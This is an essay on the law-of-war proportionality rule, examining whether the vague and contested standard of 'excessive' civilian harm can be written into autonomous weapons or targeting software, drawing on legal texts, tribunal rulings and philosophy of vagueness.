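# Vagueness, contestability and the automation of proportionality judgements in war

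## The proportionality rule and the question of automating it

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, accepts that attacks on military targets will sometimes kill civilians. Its proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Commanders apply the rule daily without an official scale or formula, and conscientious people can reach opposite answers about the same attack.

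Suppose a commander wants to bomb an enemy headquarters in a town. The headquarters is a valuable target, but the commander's staff expect the attack to kill 100 civilians who live and work around it. Is that excessive? Lawyers and officers have long had to answer such questions themselves, but now software might answer them, in whole or in part.

Governments are discussing weapons of this sort but have agreed on little. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of weapon, ended in Geneva without opening negotiations on legal rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*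 (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers and adds that whether future measures will be binding is still undecided. However, the proportionality rule already binds attackers, whatever weapon they choose.

### The elements of the rule

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions was the first treaty to codify the rule. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits any attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977). Article 57 repeats this wording twice, first to require planners to refrain from launching such an attack, and then to require that an attack be cancelled or suspended if the excess becomes apparent only later.

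Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, according to a speaker at a Sanremo roundtable (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). But in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude from the practice of states that the rule is also customary law. It therefore binds states that have not joined the Protocol, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

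An *attack*, under Article 49, is an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A single bomb can be an attack, but the weighing sometimes has to cover more than one. At least ten states declared, on joining the Protocol, that the advantage to consider is that of the attack as a whole. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, gives the case of several anti-aircraft sites in one area. Destroying one may achieve little unless the others are destroyed too, so the attacker should assess them together. Gillard insists that civilian harm be assessed over the same actions as the advantage. If the commander counts the headquarters attack as part of a larger operation to claim a larger advantage, the civilian deaths from the rest of that operation count as well.

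*Expected incidental harm* is harm to civilians or civilian objects in the course of an attack on a military target. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count, and neither do inconvenience and ordinary fear. Displacement is not on the treaty's list either, although Gillard would give the destruction of homes extra weight because it drives people out. The harm need not be immediate. If bombing a power station stops the water purification plants, and people then die of disease, those deaths count if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen each step. A less likely harm carries less weight.

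The advantage, by contrast, has to be *concrete and direct*. Under the British military manual, quoted in Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of experts, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the gain must be "identifiable and quantifiable" and flow directly from the attack. Political gains do not count, and neither does damage to the morale of the enemy's population. Probability matters here too. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the prosecution argued that a target's value has to be judged relative to the likelihood of destroying or neutralising it. If the staff think there is an even chance that the headquarters moved last night, the prosecution's approach reduces the advantage by about half, while the risk to the 100 civilians stays the same.

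The remaining term, *excessive*, causes most of the difficulty. The ICRC's original draft used "proportionate", but Gillard reports that some states would not accept that word, and the negotiators replaced it. Neither the Protocol nor the military manuals explain how to interpret "excessive", and lawyers disagree about how large the imbalance has to be. Comparing death tolls clearly does not settle the question. *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a Lieber Institute essay that surveys the legal uses of proportionality, points out that an attack is not unlawful merely because it kills six combatants and seven civilians. In an example close to the headquarters case, the essay says that killing the commander of a major enemy unit could justify "significant" civilian harm, which it does not quantify, whereas killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify no civilian deaths.

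Gillard describes the difficulty as comparing two incommensurable things, meaning that lives and military advantage have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal faced the same problem. Its list of unresolved questions, reproduced in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, included what relative values to assign to military advantage and to the injury of non-combatants.

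### Expectation, not outcome

Lawyers judge compliance by what the attackers expected, or should have expected, when they made the decision. The tribunal's judges in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. According to the Lieber Institute essay, the actual consequences matter only as evidence of what the people responsible believed or ought to have believed.

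So if the staff expect 100 deaths, but a false alarm empties the street a minute before the bomb falls, the decision to attack is as lawful or unlawful as if the street had stayed full. Likewise, a staff that searched diligently and expected five deaths has not necessarily broken the rule if 95 more people turn out to have been sheltering in a cellar. But attackers cannot excuse a low estimate if they made it without looking carefully. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and the Galić test assumes reasonable use of the information available.

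### Neighbouring rules

The proportionality rule applies only once an attack has satisfied the principle of distinction. That principle, in Article 48, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes "an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. A working headquarters qualifies, but a school that nobody uses for military purposes does not, so bombing the school would be unlawful however much military advantage the attacker expected.

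Article 57 also obliges planners to choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, to give effective warning where circumstances permit, and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to pick the one that endangers civilians least. These precautions are required even when the expected harm would not be excessive. If the commander could destroy the same headquarters at three in the morning without losing any military advantage, and kill 40 civilians instead of 100, the daytime attack is unlawful even if 100 deaths would not be excessive. The headquarters example is therefore useful only if we assume that the commander has already taken every feasible precaution and 100 deaths are still expected.

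Other branches of law use "proportionality" for other tests. In the law on going to war, proportionality limits a state acting in self-defence to the force it needs to stop or repel the armed attack against it. A state can meet that test and still carry out bombings that are disproportionate under the rule on attacks, which is no looser for a state with a just cause. Human rights law is much stricter about killing. Police may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim and strictly proportionate to it, so no police force could justify the deaths of 100 bystanders in the way a military commander might try to.

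The corresponding war crime is narrower than the rule. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the court's founding treaty, makes it a crime in international armed conflict to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The Protocol has neither "clearly" nor "overall". The first addition means that a prosecutor must prove an obvious excess. The second allows a wider view of the advantage, which may or may not be close in time or place to the object of the attack, according to the court's *Elements of Crimes*, a companion text that sets out what the prosecution must prove. The prosecutor must also show that the accused knew the harm would be clearly excessive, and a footnote in the *Elements* describes reaching that conclusion as a "value judgement". Article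 10 of the Statute leaves the rest of international law unchanged, so a commander may still break the proportionality rule without committing a crime that the court could punish.

### What software might do

Two kinds of system come up in this debate. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, such as a drone that circles over a valley and dives on whatever its sensors classify as a tank. A decision aid is software that gives people estimates, rankings or recommendations about targets and leaves the decision to them, such as a program that shows an officer a building, a suggested bomb and an estimate of how many people are inside.

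The rule requires someone to estimate the civilian harm, estimate the military advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. (Gisel's report uses the same division.) Either system could take over more or less of this work. With an autonomous weapon, no person does any of it at the moment of attack, so either the software does it or people settle these questions before they activate the weapon. A decision aid might supply only the casualty estimate, or it might label the attack "proportionate" and wait for an officer to agree.

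Estimating harm looks the most like ordinary engineering. The inputs include the size of the bomb, the strength of the walls and the number of people at home at a given hour, and investigators can later compare the estimates with the dead and injured. Military advantage is harder to assess because the planner must predict whether the enemy's units will lose contact with one another, and for how long, and also decide how much a week of confusion at the front is worth. Gillard treats this assigning of weight as a separate step, for harm as well as for advantage. The judgement of excess cannot be checked against any measurement. After the attack on the headquarters, the staff can count bodies and listen to enemy radio traffic, but this evidence will not settle whether 100 was too many.

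### Easy cases and hard ones

Some cases are nevertheless clear. Gillard takes two from military manuals. The expected harm from bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, but the expected harm from bombing an ammunition depot with a farmer ploughing the next field would not. Gillard concludes that "excessive" is "a wide but not indeterminate standard". The examples do show that the word has some content. But Gillard notes that the tanker example tacitly assumes a small advantage and a great deal of harm, and that other facts could change the answer. Gillard also acknowledges that the manuals' examples tend to be so extreme that they reveal little about how armed forces understand the rule.

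A program that judged the tanker and depot cases correctly would not have shown much, because in each case one side of the comparison is small and the other is large. In the headquarters case both sides are large, and two experienced officers could read the same file, with its 100 expected deaths and its account of what the enemy would lose, and disagree about whether to attack.

Two people who disagree about whether the expected civilian harm from attacking a headquarters is excessive may be disagreeing about the facts, because one of them doubts the casualty figure or thinks the enemy would have a new headquarters running by nightfall. They may instead disagree because the word "excessive" is vague. Like "tall" or "bald", it has borderline cases to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Or they may hold rival values, so that each uses "excessive" to express a different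 standard for weighing civilian lives against military gain and defends that standard as the right one.

Two officers who disagree about whether an attack on a headquarters would be excessive may differ over the facts, over how to apply a vague word, or over values, and a real disagreement could involve all three. These disagreements look alike from the outside, but they pose different problems for a programmer. If the officers differ only over the facts, a more accurate estimate should bring them to agree, which is a good reason to build better sensors and models. If "excessive" is vague and an attack expected to kill 100 civilians is a borderline case, no further information will settle it. The programmer must still decide what the system does, and could have it refer the case to a person or could draw a line somewhere in the borderline range, admitting that a slightly higher or lower one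 would have done as well. That defence fails if the officers hold rival values. Suppose the program rejects any attack on a headquarters that it expects to kill more than 60 civilians. An officer who thinks 100 deaths acceptable will object that the program forbids lawful attacks, and one who would stop at 10 will object that it permits unlawful ones. Both can fairly ask who gave the programmer the authority to set the limit at 60.

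## What vagueness and contestability are, and how to tell them apart

Lawyers often call a term vague because it is unclear, but a term can be unclear in several ways. American courts sometimes strike down a statute as "void for vagueness", and *Vagueness in law and language* (Waldron, 1994) examines the problems of meaning that lawyers associate with that doctrine. Anesa (2014) separates ambiguity, contestability and fuzziness in the wording of legislation. Ambiguity causes the least trouble for the proportionality rule. An ambiguous word has two meanings, as "bank" does, and speakers can clear up a misunderstanding by saying which one they intend. Two officers who disagree about the headquarters could try this, but both would probably say they mean "excessive" in the sense of Article 51, and they would still disagree.

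### Borderline cases and the paradox of the heap

In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice to define the borderline cases of a vague word as those in which "one just does not know whether to apply the expression" or withhold it, even though one knows the facts. Endicott adds that the doubt must not come from a poor grasp of the language. A man 1.8 metres in height, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not settle the question.

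"Excessive" has borderline cases in this sense only if people can agree on the facts and still doubt whether the word applies. Suppose the commander's staff agree on the expected number of deaths and on how losing the headquarters would hurt the enemy. If an officer accepts both estimates and still cannot say whether the harm is excessive, the remaining doubt is evaluative.

Vague words also give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ancient Greeks recognised that "heap" means something like many grains piled up. Taking one grain away from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But anyone who accepts this and keeps applying it will end up calling a single grain a heap.

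The same reasoning works with civilian deaths. Take an officer who is sure that 100 would be too many for this headquarters:

1. An attack expected to kill 100 civilians would be excessive.
2. For any number n, if an attack expected to kill n civilians would be excessive, so would an otherwise identical attack expected to kill n − 1.
3. So an attack expected to kill 99 would be excessive, and so would one expected to kill 98, and so on down to an attack expected to kill nobody.

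The conclusion is absurd, but the officer firmly holds the first premise, and the second looks reasonable because it is hard to believe that 73 deaths are excessive and 72 are not. The argument also works when counting up. An attack expected to kill nobody is not excessive, and if one more death can never make the difference, an attack expected to kill 10,000 is not excessive either.

Someone who thinks a human life matters far more than a grain of sand can still accept the second premise, which is only that no single death makes a lawful attack unlawful. The steps can also be much smaller than one death, because the rule concerns expected harm. Closing a side street might remove a one-in-a-hundred chance that one more person dies, which lowers the expected toll by a hundredth of a death. Few people would think that this alone could make an unlawful attack lawful.

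In a companion article, *Vagueness and Legal Theory* (1997), Endicott uses the size of the step to compare how vague words are. If the second premise still holds for steps of ten deaths, "excessive" is vaguer than if it holds only for steps of one.

The Rome Statute's phrase "clearly excessive" has borderline cases too, since one death more or less also seems unlikely to separate clearly excessive attacks from doubtful ones. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It complicates having a program refer borderline cases to a person, because the programmer would have to specify where the borderline cases begin, and there seems to be no sharp line there either.

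### What is true in a borderline case

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. To compare their answers, suppose everybody agrees that more than 80 deaths would be excessive for this headquarters and that fewer than 40 would not. Suppose also that the staff expect 60.

Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson, reject the second premise. As Silk explains in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, they hold that a vague word has an exact boundary which nobody can know. If 57 deaths are excessive and 56 are not, then 60 deaths are excessive and an officer who disagrees is mistaken, but nobody could ever find this out. Epistemicism leaves ordinary logic intact, but it requires a boundary that nobody remembers setting. Its defenders reply that the boundary depends on how people use the word. Endicott is unconvinced and thinks it misleading to talk of boundaries at all.

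Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. In the example, a line anywhere between 40 and 80 is acceptable. They count a statement as true if it is true wherever the line is drawn within that range, and false if it is false wherever the line is drawn. It is therefore true that 100 deaths would be excessive, but neither true nor false that 60 would be. The second premise is false, because every acceptable line separates some number from the next one down, although the lines do not all do so at the same number.

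Others allow statements to be partly true. Suppose that "n deaths would be excessive" has a degree of truth that rises evenly from 0 at 40 deaths to 1 at 80. At 60 it is half true. Each death changes the degree by 0.025, so by one common method of calculation, each step of the argument is true to degree 0.975. The officer who accepts a step makes only a small error, but 40 small errors lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. Some programmers have used this idea, called fuzzy logic, to write the proportionality rule into software.

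Supervaluation and degrees of truth both face the problem of higher-order vagueness. The range from 40 to 80 has sharp ends, and a claim that doubt stops at exactly 80 is no easier to believe than a claim that excess starts at exactly 57. Endicott reports a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, that supervaluationists divide all cases into three sets.

Scott Soames, whose argument Silk examines, thinks the rules of language leave some cases undefined, and that speakers may settle them either way to suit their purposes. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park and a judge has to decide whether skateboards count. If the city wanted to reduce pollution, the judge can let them in, and if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths, the judge can keep them out. Soames thinks this is why vague words are useful to legislators, who can leave hard cases to somebody with more information.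 Silk replies that epistemicists can explain the same practice, because the legislators' purpose may help determine where the word's hidden boundary lies.

Silk concludes that the choice between these theories matters less to the law than many authors suppose. It probably matters little to a programmer either, because neither an epistemicist nor a supervaluationist could supply a better limit than 60. The epistemicist would expect 60 to miss the true boundary, and the supervaluationist would call it one acceptable line among many.

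### Open texture

A word that has no borderline cases today may acquire some tomorrow. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture and described it as "something like possibility of vagueness". He started from Wittgenstein's example of an object that is like a chair except that it disappears and reappears now and then. No rule settles whether the word "chair" applies to it. H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal philosophy. He used it to mean that general words have a core where they clearly apply and a surrounding "penumbra" where their application is in doubt. Endicott sees no need to separate open texture from vagueness, since the meaning of "bald" does not depend on whether any borderline cases exist.

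Waismann's observation is still useful to anyone who has to write instructions in advance, as is Endicott's related one about an Ontario regulation. Hunters there may not take a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long. The number is exact, but the rule does not settle whether they may take a bullfrog with one tibia above the limit and one below. Endicott calls such a rule incomplete, and a limit of 60 expected deaths would be incomplete in the same way. Suppose an attack would probably kill nobody but has a one per cent chance of setting off an explosion that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 50, so the program would permit the attack, although whoever chose the limit may never have considered such a risk.

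### Gallie's contested concepts

Vagueness explains how a conscientious officer can be unable to decide, but it explains less well how two officers can each be certain and disagree.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two remarks about a painting. People who argue over "This picture is painted in oils" normally agree about what oil paint is, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. A dispute over "This picture is a work of art" can continue even when both sides agree on every fact about the canvas, because they may disagree about what makes something art. Gallie thought such disputes could be "perfectly genuine", with respectable arguments on each side, even though no argument would end them.

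To explain how this is possible, Gallie imagines a championship in a game something like skittles. It has no points, no judges and no closing date, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win everyone else over to their team and to their view of good bowling. A scoring system could not settle the argument, because the supporters disagree about what should score.

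Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept generalise from this game. The word must express an appraisal. The thing it appraises must have several features, and people must be able to rank the importance of those features differently without absurdity. The standard must also be open, meaning that new circumstances can modify it in ways nobody could prescribe beforehand. Gallie treats these four conditions as necessary and completes the definition with a fifth, that each party knows others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria. Two further conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. All the users must accept the authority of an original example, such as an admired team of the past, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what that example achieved.

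"Excessive" fits most of this description. It is a term of criticism, whereas Gallie had words of praise in mind, but "proportionate", the word in the ICRC's draft, would serve equally well. Applying it means weighing deaths, injuries, damage to homes and several kinds of military gain. One officer may give most importance to the people living around the headquarters and another to shortening the battle, while both claim the authority of the same treaty. The last condition is doubtful. Rivalry between bowling styles may well improve bowling, but it is much less obvious that rivalry between standards for killing civilians improves the conduct of war. Gallie acknowledged that such a contest could do too much harm. In that case people would have less reason to keep using the contested word, though this would not make them agree.

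### How people without shared criteria can disagree

Gallie considered the objection that the teams' supporters may be talking about different things. If one group means the fastest bowlers and the other the straightest, both could be right. He replied that the teams are all trying to continue the same way of playing, which they learned from the same example.

Ronald Dworkin approached the problem through law. He accused Hart of assuming that lawyers all follow shared linguistic criteria when they judge what the law is, and named this mistake the "semantic sting". Competent lawyers who know the facts do sincerely disagree about what the law is. If the assumption were right, they never could, and there would be no law to disagree about wherever the shared criteria gave no answer.

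Endicott's entry *Law and Language* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an English case of this kind. A statute required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court held in 1951 that it was one for the purposes of the statute. Both courts understood English and neither disputed what Burr had done, yet they still seem to have disagreed about something.

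Dworkin distinguishes a *concept* from people's *conceptions* of it. A parent who tells a child to treat others fairly has some examples in mind, but wants the child to do what is fair, not merely copy the examples. If the child later shows that one of the examples was unfair, the parent can admit the mistake without changing the instruction. Similarly, two officers can share a concept of excess but have different conceptions of it, so each can think the other is wrong about the same thing.

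Some deny that the parties must share a meaning. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, describe an influential alternative, on which people in moral and legal disputes are negotiating over what a word should mean. On that view, the officers are negotiating over how "excessive" should be used. They would still have reason to argue, because the use they settle on will determine which attacks go ahead.

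### Objections to a sharp separation

Dworkin also argued that words such as "fair" are not vague at all. The disputes that interested him were over what he called *pivotal* cases, which each side thinks are clear, whereas the parties to a typical dispute over a vague word are unsure about a borderline case.

Endicott accepts that such disputes exist but denies that they stop a word from being vague. Solitary confinement for 24 hours a day is cruel, and so is one minute less. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that one minute a day is cruel. The same problem arises with "careless driving". A lawyer may need a theory of what drivers owe other people to apply the term, but no sensible theory will make driving careless because the tyres have lost one more molecule of rubber. Similarly, an officer with a complete theory of civilian protection will probably still struggle to justify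 treating 59 civilian deaths as proportionate and 60 as disproportionate.

Endicott's examples show that contestable words are usually vague as well, but they do not show that contestability and vagueness are the same. Endicott allows that someone could invent a contestable word that was perfectly precise. For example, one army might define "excessive", for this headquarters, as more than 10 expected deaths and another as more than 150, with each calling its definition the right reading of the treaty. Neither definition would have borderline cases, but the armies would disagree about every number from 11 to 150.

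Applying even a plain descriptive word can require a value judgement, which also blurs the line between vagueness and contestability. To decide whether the chicken coop was a vehicle, the courts had to weigh the purpose of protecting road surfaces against the principle that criminal statutes should give clear warning. A word is therefore not contestable in Gallie's sense merely because applying it requires a value judgement.

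In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, Väyrynen questions whether contestability is distinctive of evaluative words. Suppose one day of illness brings long, mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on how much weight duration has relative to intensity, and people can defend different weightings. Yet Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not evaluative in its meaning, even if pain is always bad. Biologists can similarly disagree about which criteria matter most in defining a species, and economists about which functions of money matter most in deciding whether something is money. These words are like "democratic" and "just" in that each combines several dimensions.

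This is a good reason not to infer that "excessive" is evaluative merely because people weigh its components differently. A better reason to think it evaluative is that calling the expected harm excessive amounts to saying that the attack must not go ahead. Väyrynen's argument does not undermine the difference between contestability and vagueness. A note in the paper, citing later work by Waldron, says that people may contest the core of a concept as well as its borderlines.

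Väyrynen also disputes that contests of this sort never end. If a hospital is short of painkillers, its doctors may agree to put intensity before duration when deciding whom to treat first. Allied commanders could likewise agree on a weight for a campaign, meaning the number of expected civilian deaths they will treat as justified by one unit of military advantage. But outsiders, such as the people who live around the headquarters, would have had no part in the agreement and might consider the weight outrageous.

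### Lives, advantage and the missing common scale

Another explanation for the trouble is incommensurability, the lack of a common scale that Gillard saw between civilian harm and military advantage. Endicott gives the example of choosing a rope that should be both strong and light. An engineer can write a formula that combines strength and weight into a single score. But if the two qualities have no common measure, and one rope is slightly stronger and slightly heavier than another, the formula's ranking of them is a stipulation, because there is no correct ranking to discover.

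The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to recognise such cases. Suppose that a teaching job offers better hours and a legal job better pay, and that neither seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, a small rise in the teacher's pay would make teaching the better choice. If it does not, the jobs were not equal. Similarly, an officer at the headquarters who cannot say whether 60 deaths outweigh the advantage may be no more able to say so about 59. In that case, the deaths and the advantage were not equal at 60, and weighing them more precisely would not help.

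Endicott treats this kind of incommensurability as a form of vagueness, because enough small changes eventually decide the matter. Teaching is clearly better if the salary is high enough, and the attack on the headquarters is clearly not excessive if the death toll is low enough. Silk disagrees, arguing that the lack of an answer to "Is this job better than that one?" does not by itself make "better" vague in the sense that produces the paradox of the heap.

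Raz also discusses cases in which the small changes bring a different decision no closer. A mother who receives ever larger offers for her child does not come closer to selling. Someone who thinks that no military advantage can justify killing a bystander regards civilian lives in this way, and so has no borderline cases. That view is incompatible with the proportionality rule, which permits some attacks that are expected to kill civilians.

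Judges in constitutional law use a different test, also called proportionality, to balance conflicting principles. Sceptics have cited both incommensurability and vagueness as reasons to think that this balancing is irrational. Ríos Carrillo argues in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* that balancing can survive the challenge. Either way, we cannot infer from the lack of a common scale which kind of disagreement the officers have. Without one, a single officer could be unable to choose a weight, which looks like vagueness, or two officers could adopt different weights and defend them on principle, which is contestability.

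### Four practical tests

We can ask four practical questions to find out what sort of disagreement people have. Each requires them to agree on the facts first, because an officer who privately expects 20 deaths and one who privately expects 200 are not judging the same attack.

**Does a stipulated line end the dispute?** If a clothing shop decides that "tall" sizes start at 1.85 metres, customers have little reason to protest that the true boundary is 1.84. If a legislature decides that solitary confinement is cruel only above 20 hours a day, people who think ten hours is cruel will say the legislature is wrong and dispute the number. The same would happen if a general staff announced that up to 100 deaths are acceptable in an attack on a headquarters and some of its officers thought the limit should be much lower. But the test can mislead, because people may resist a line on "tall" if their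 jobs depend on it, or accept a line on "excessive" because they are under orders. It is therefore important to ask why people object or don't.

**Do they think each other mistaken?** Two people who disagree about whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall can usually accept that both answers are reasonable. (An epistemicist would say that one of them is wrong, but that neither has grounds for saying which.) People who disagree about whether the death penalty is cruel do not accept this. If one officer approves the headquarters attack and another refuses, and both say afterwards that the decision could have gone either way, vagueness is the likelier explanation. If the one who refused says that the other has permitted a crime, they probably have different standards.

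**Do they disagree only near the edge?** This test follows from Dworkin's pivotal cases and is probably the most informative. It requires asking each officer about a range of death tolls instead of one. Suppose the first officer calls anything up to 5 deaths acceptable and anything above 15 excessive, and hesitates in between. The second hesitates only between 120 and 180. At 100 deaths, they give opposite answers without hesitating. People who disagree about who is tall rarely disagree in this way once they have agreed whether they mean children or basketball players.

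A defender of vagueness could reply that the borderline range of "excessive" is very wide, perhaps from 5 to 180, and that both officers are overconfident about cases inside it. This is a serious reply, since Endicott warns against treating borderline cases as a thin fringe and suggests that, for words like "good", whole groups of options may be borderline. The reply becomes less plausible if the officers learn of each other's answers, reconsider, and still give reasons for thinking the other wrong.

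**Does one person waver over the same case?** If an officer receives the same file twice and approves the attack once and refuses it once, without having learned anything new, the case is probably borderline. If officers each answer consistently but disagree with one another, that suggests rival standards. But someone may also waver because they feel the pull of two moral principles, and someone else may answer consistently only because they memorised a number in training. Endicott notes that a person going through a heap series must begin to doubt somewhere, but could just as well have begun to doubt at a different point. A single round of questions can therefore make a person's limit look sharper than it is.

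By these tests, "tall" is vague but hardly contestable. "Cruel" is both vague and contestable, because people hesitate over how many hours of isolation are cruel and also confidently disagree about whether whole types of punishment are. "Excessive" would also be both if real officers answered as the two imaginary ones do, since each imaginary officer has a blurred limit and the two limits are far apart.

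A programmer could not satisfy both officers by averaging their views. The first officer hesitates over a range centred on 10 deaths, and the second over a range centred on 150. Averaging these midpoints gives a limit of 80, which both officers would reject without hesitation.

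## What legal texts, rulings and scholars show about "excessive"

Lawyers have argued over the proportionality rule since states negotiated it in the 1970s. We can examine their disagreements with the same four tests we used for the two imaginary officers who would both reject a limit of 80. The results are less certain, because nobody asked these lawyers to judge one attack at a series of death tolls.

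At the Geneva conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, states objected to the proposed rule for two different reasons. Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025) that Romania, Iraq and Egypt were among those that wanted no such rule, because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Other states thought the draft too uncertain. Hungary and Czechoslovakia suggested deleting it, while Norway and Sweden wanted it narrower and more precise. Canada and Australia replied that soldiers and civilians are often so close together that a total ban on harming civilians would be unrealistic. A sharper definition might have satisfied Norway and Sweden, but it would not have satisfied Romania, which objected to any trading of civilian lives for military gain. The conference kept the rule and made it subject to the precautions now in Article 57.

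### The doubtful middle

In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC left attackers "a fairly broad margin of judgment" in deciding what is excessive. Gillard quotes the phrase with approval, alongside the description of "excessive" as wide but not indeterminate. Both descriptions fit a vague word, which has doubtful cases between the clear ones.

In the Kupreškić case of 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) described attacks in a "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness". They suggested that an army that keeps launching such attacks may break the law through their cumulative effect, even if no single attack clearly does. The committee on the NATO bombing, which reported to the tribunal's prosecutor, answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. But the judges had described attacks of doubtful legality, so the committee's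 answer works only if a doubtful attack counts as lawful, and lawyers disagree about that.

*'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012) describes a US Army training course that Wright attended in April 2007, before serving in Iraq as a military lawyer. The speakers included a legal planner from the Israeli military, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an American commentator on humanitarian law. Wright asked whether there was a consensus on what is "excessive". The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "clearly unreasonable" or just "unreasonable". Wright later reviewed the commentaries, scholarship and rulings, concluded that excessiveness cannot be defined, and proposed a seven-step procedure for planning attacks.

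The panellists may have used different words for the same vague limit, or they may have had different limits in mind, since an attack can be unreasonable without shocking anyone's conscience. A staff that refused only shocking attacks on the headquarters would approve more attacks than one that refused all unreasonable ones. Follow-up questions about specific death tolls might have shown which explanation was right, but Wright does not report any.

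The NATO committee described disagreements of both kinds, vagueness and contestability, without using those terms. It expected commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories to disagree sometimes "in close cases", but to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate. People disagree about vague words in this way. The committee also doubted that human rights lawyers and seasoned combat commanders would agree on how much military advantage is worth compared with harm to civilians. It did not limit this doubt to close cases, and people with different values can disagree about an attack that each of them finds clear. It had no survey to support either prediction. The committee recommended using the values of "the reasonable military commander", which settles the disagreement between the two professions in the commanders' favour.

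### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Lawyers also disagree about what a commander should do in the doubtful middle. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque takes up this question in Just Security's *Proportionality and Doubt*, a response to Gillard's paper. Haque imagines attackers who have verified that a building is a military objective and who know that bombing it will almost certainly kill several people nearby. The argument runs as follows:

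1. Suppose the attackers suspect that these people are combatants but seriously doubt it. If they are civilians, their deaths would be excessive. Under Article 50, attackers must presume that a doubtful person is a civilian, so they must hold fire.
2. Now suppose the attackers know that the people are civilians but cannot tell whether their deaths would be excessive.
3. In both cases, attacking creates a serious risk of the same wrong, which is excessive harm to civilians.
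4. There is no obvious reason why factual doubt should stop an attack when equally serious evaluative doubt does not.
5. The attackers must therefore hold fire in the second case too.

Haque adds that it would be especially illogical to forbid an attack that may kill no civilians while allowing one that certainly will. There are practical arguments too. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that an attack is proportionate, and they would have less reason to try hard if they could attack even when they failed to verify this. They may also undervalue enemy civilians and overvalue their own military advantage, perhaps without noticing, and an instruction to refrain in borderline cases would counteract this.

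The opposing view is that reasonable judgement in good faith is enough. Gillard thinks commanders comply with the rule if they collect the information they should and then assess it honestly and reasonably. She cites a legal commentary in which Bothe, Partsch and Solf likewise conclude that the best we can expect is for decision-makers to act "competently and honestly". Haque replies that telling commanders they have a margin of judgement does not explain how to use it.

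Suppose again that more than 80 deaths would clearly be excessive for the headquarters, that fewer than 40 clearly would not, and that the staff expect 60. Haque would forbid the attack, which in effect lowers the limit to 40. Gillard would allow it if the commander had investigated properly and honestly judged the harm acceptable, so under this good-faith approach the limit can rise to 80. Both sides can cite the ICRC's commentary, because the ICRC also wrote that where there is reason for hesitation, "the interests of the civilian population should prevail".

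Haque's argument depends on how strict the law is about factual doubt. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the ICTY held that a person may not be attacked when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, which is a looser test than certainty. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) reports that leading states, scholars and practitioners favour a "Balancing Approach", on which the certainty a soldier needs varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. Haque disputes that approach, but someone who accepts it could agree that factual and evaluative doubt deserve the same treatment and conclude that a large enough military advantage overrides both.

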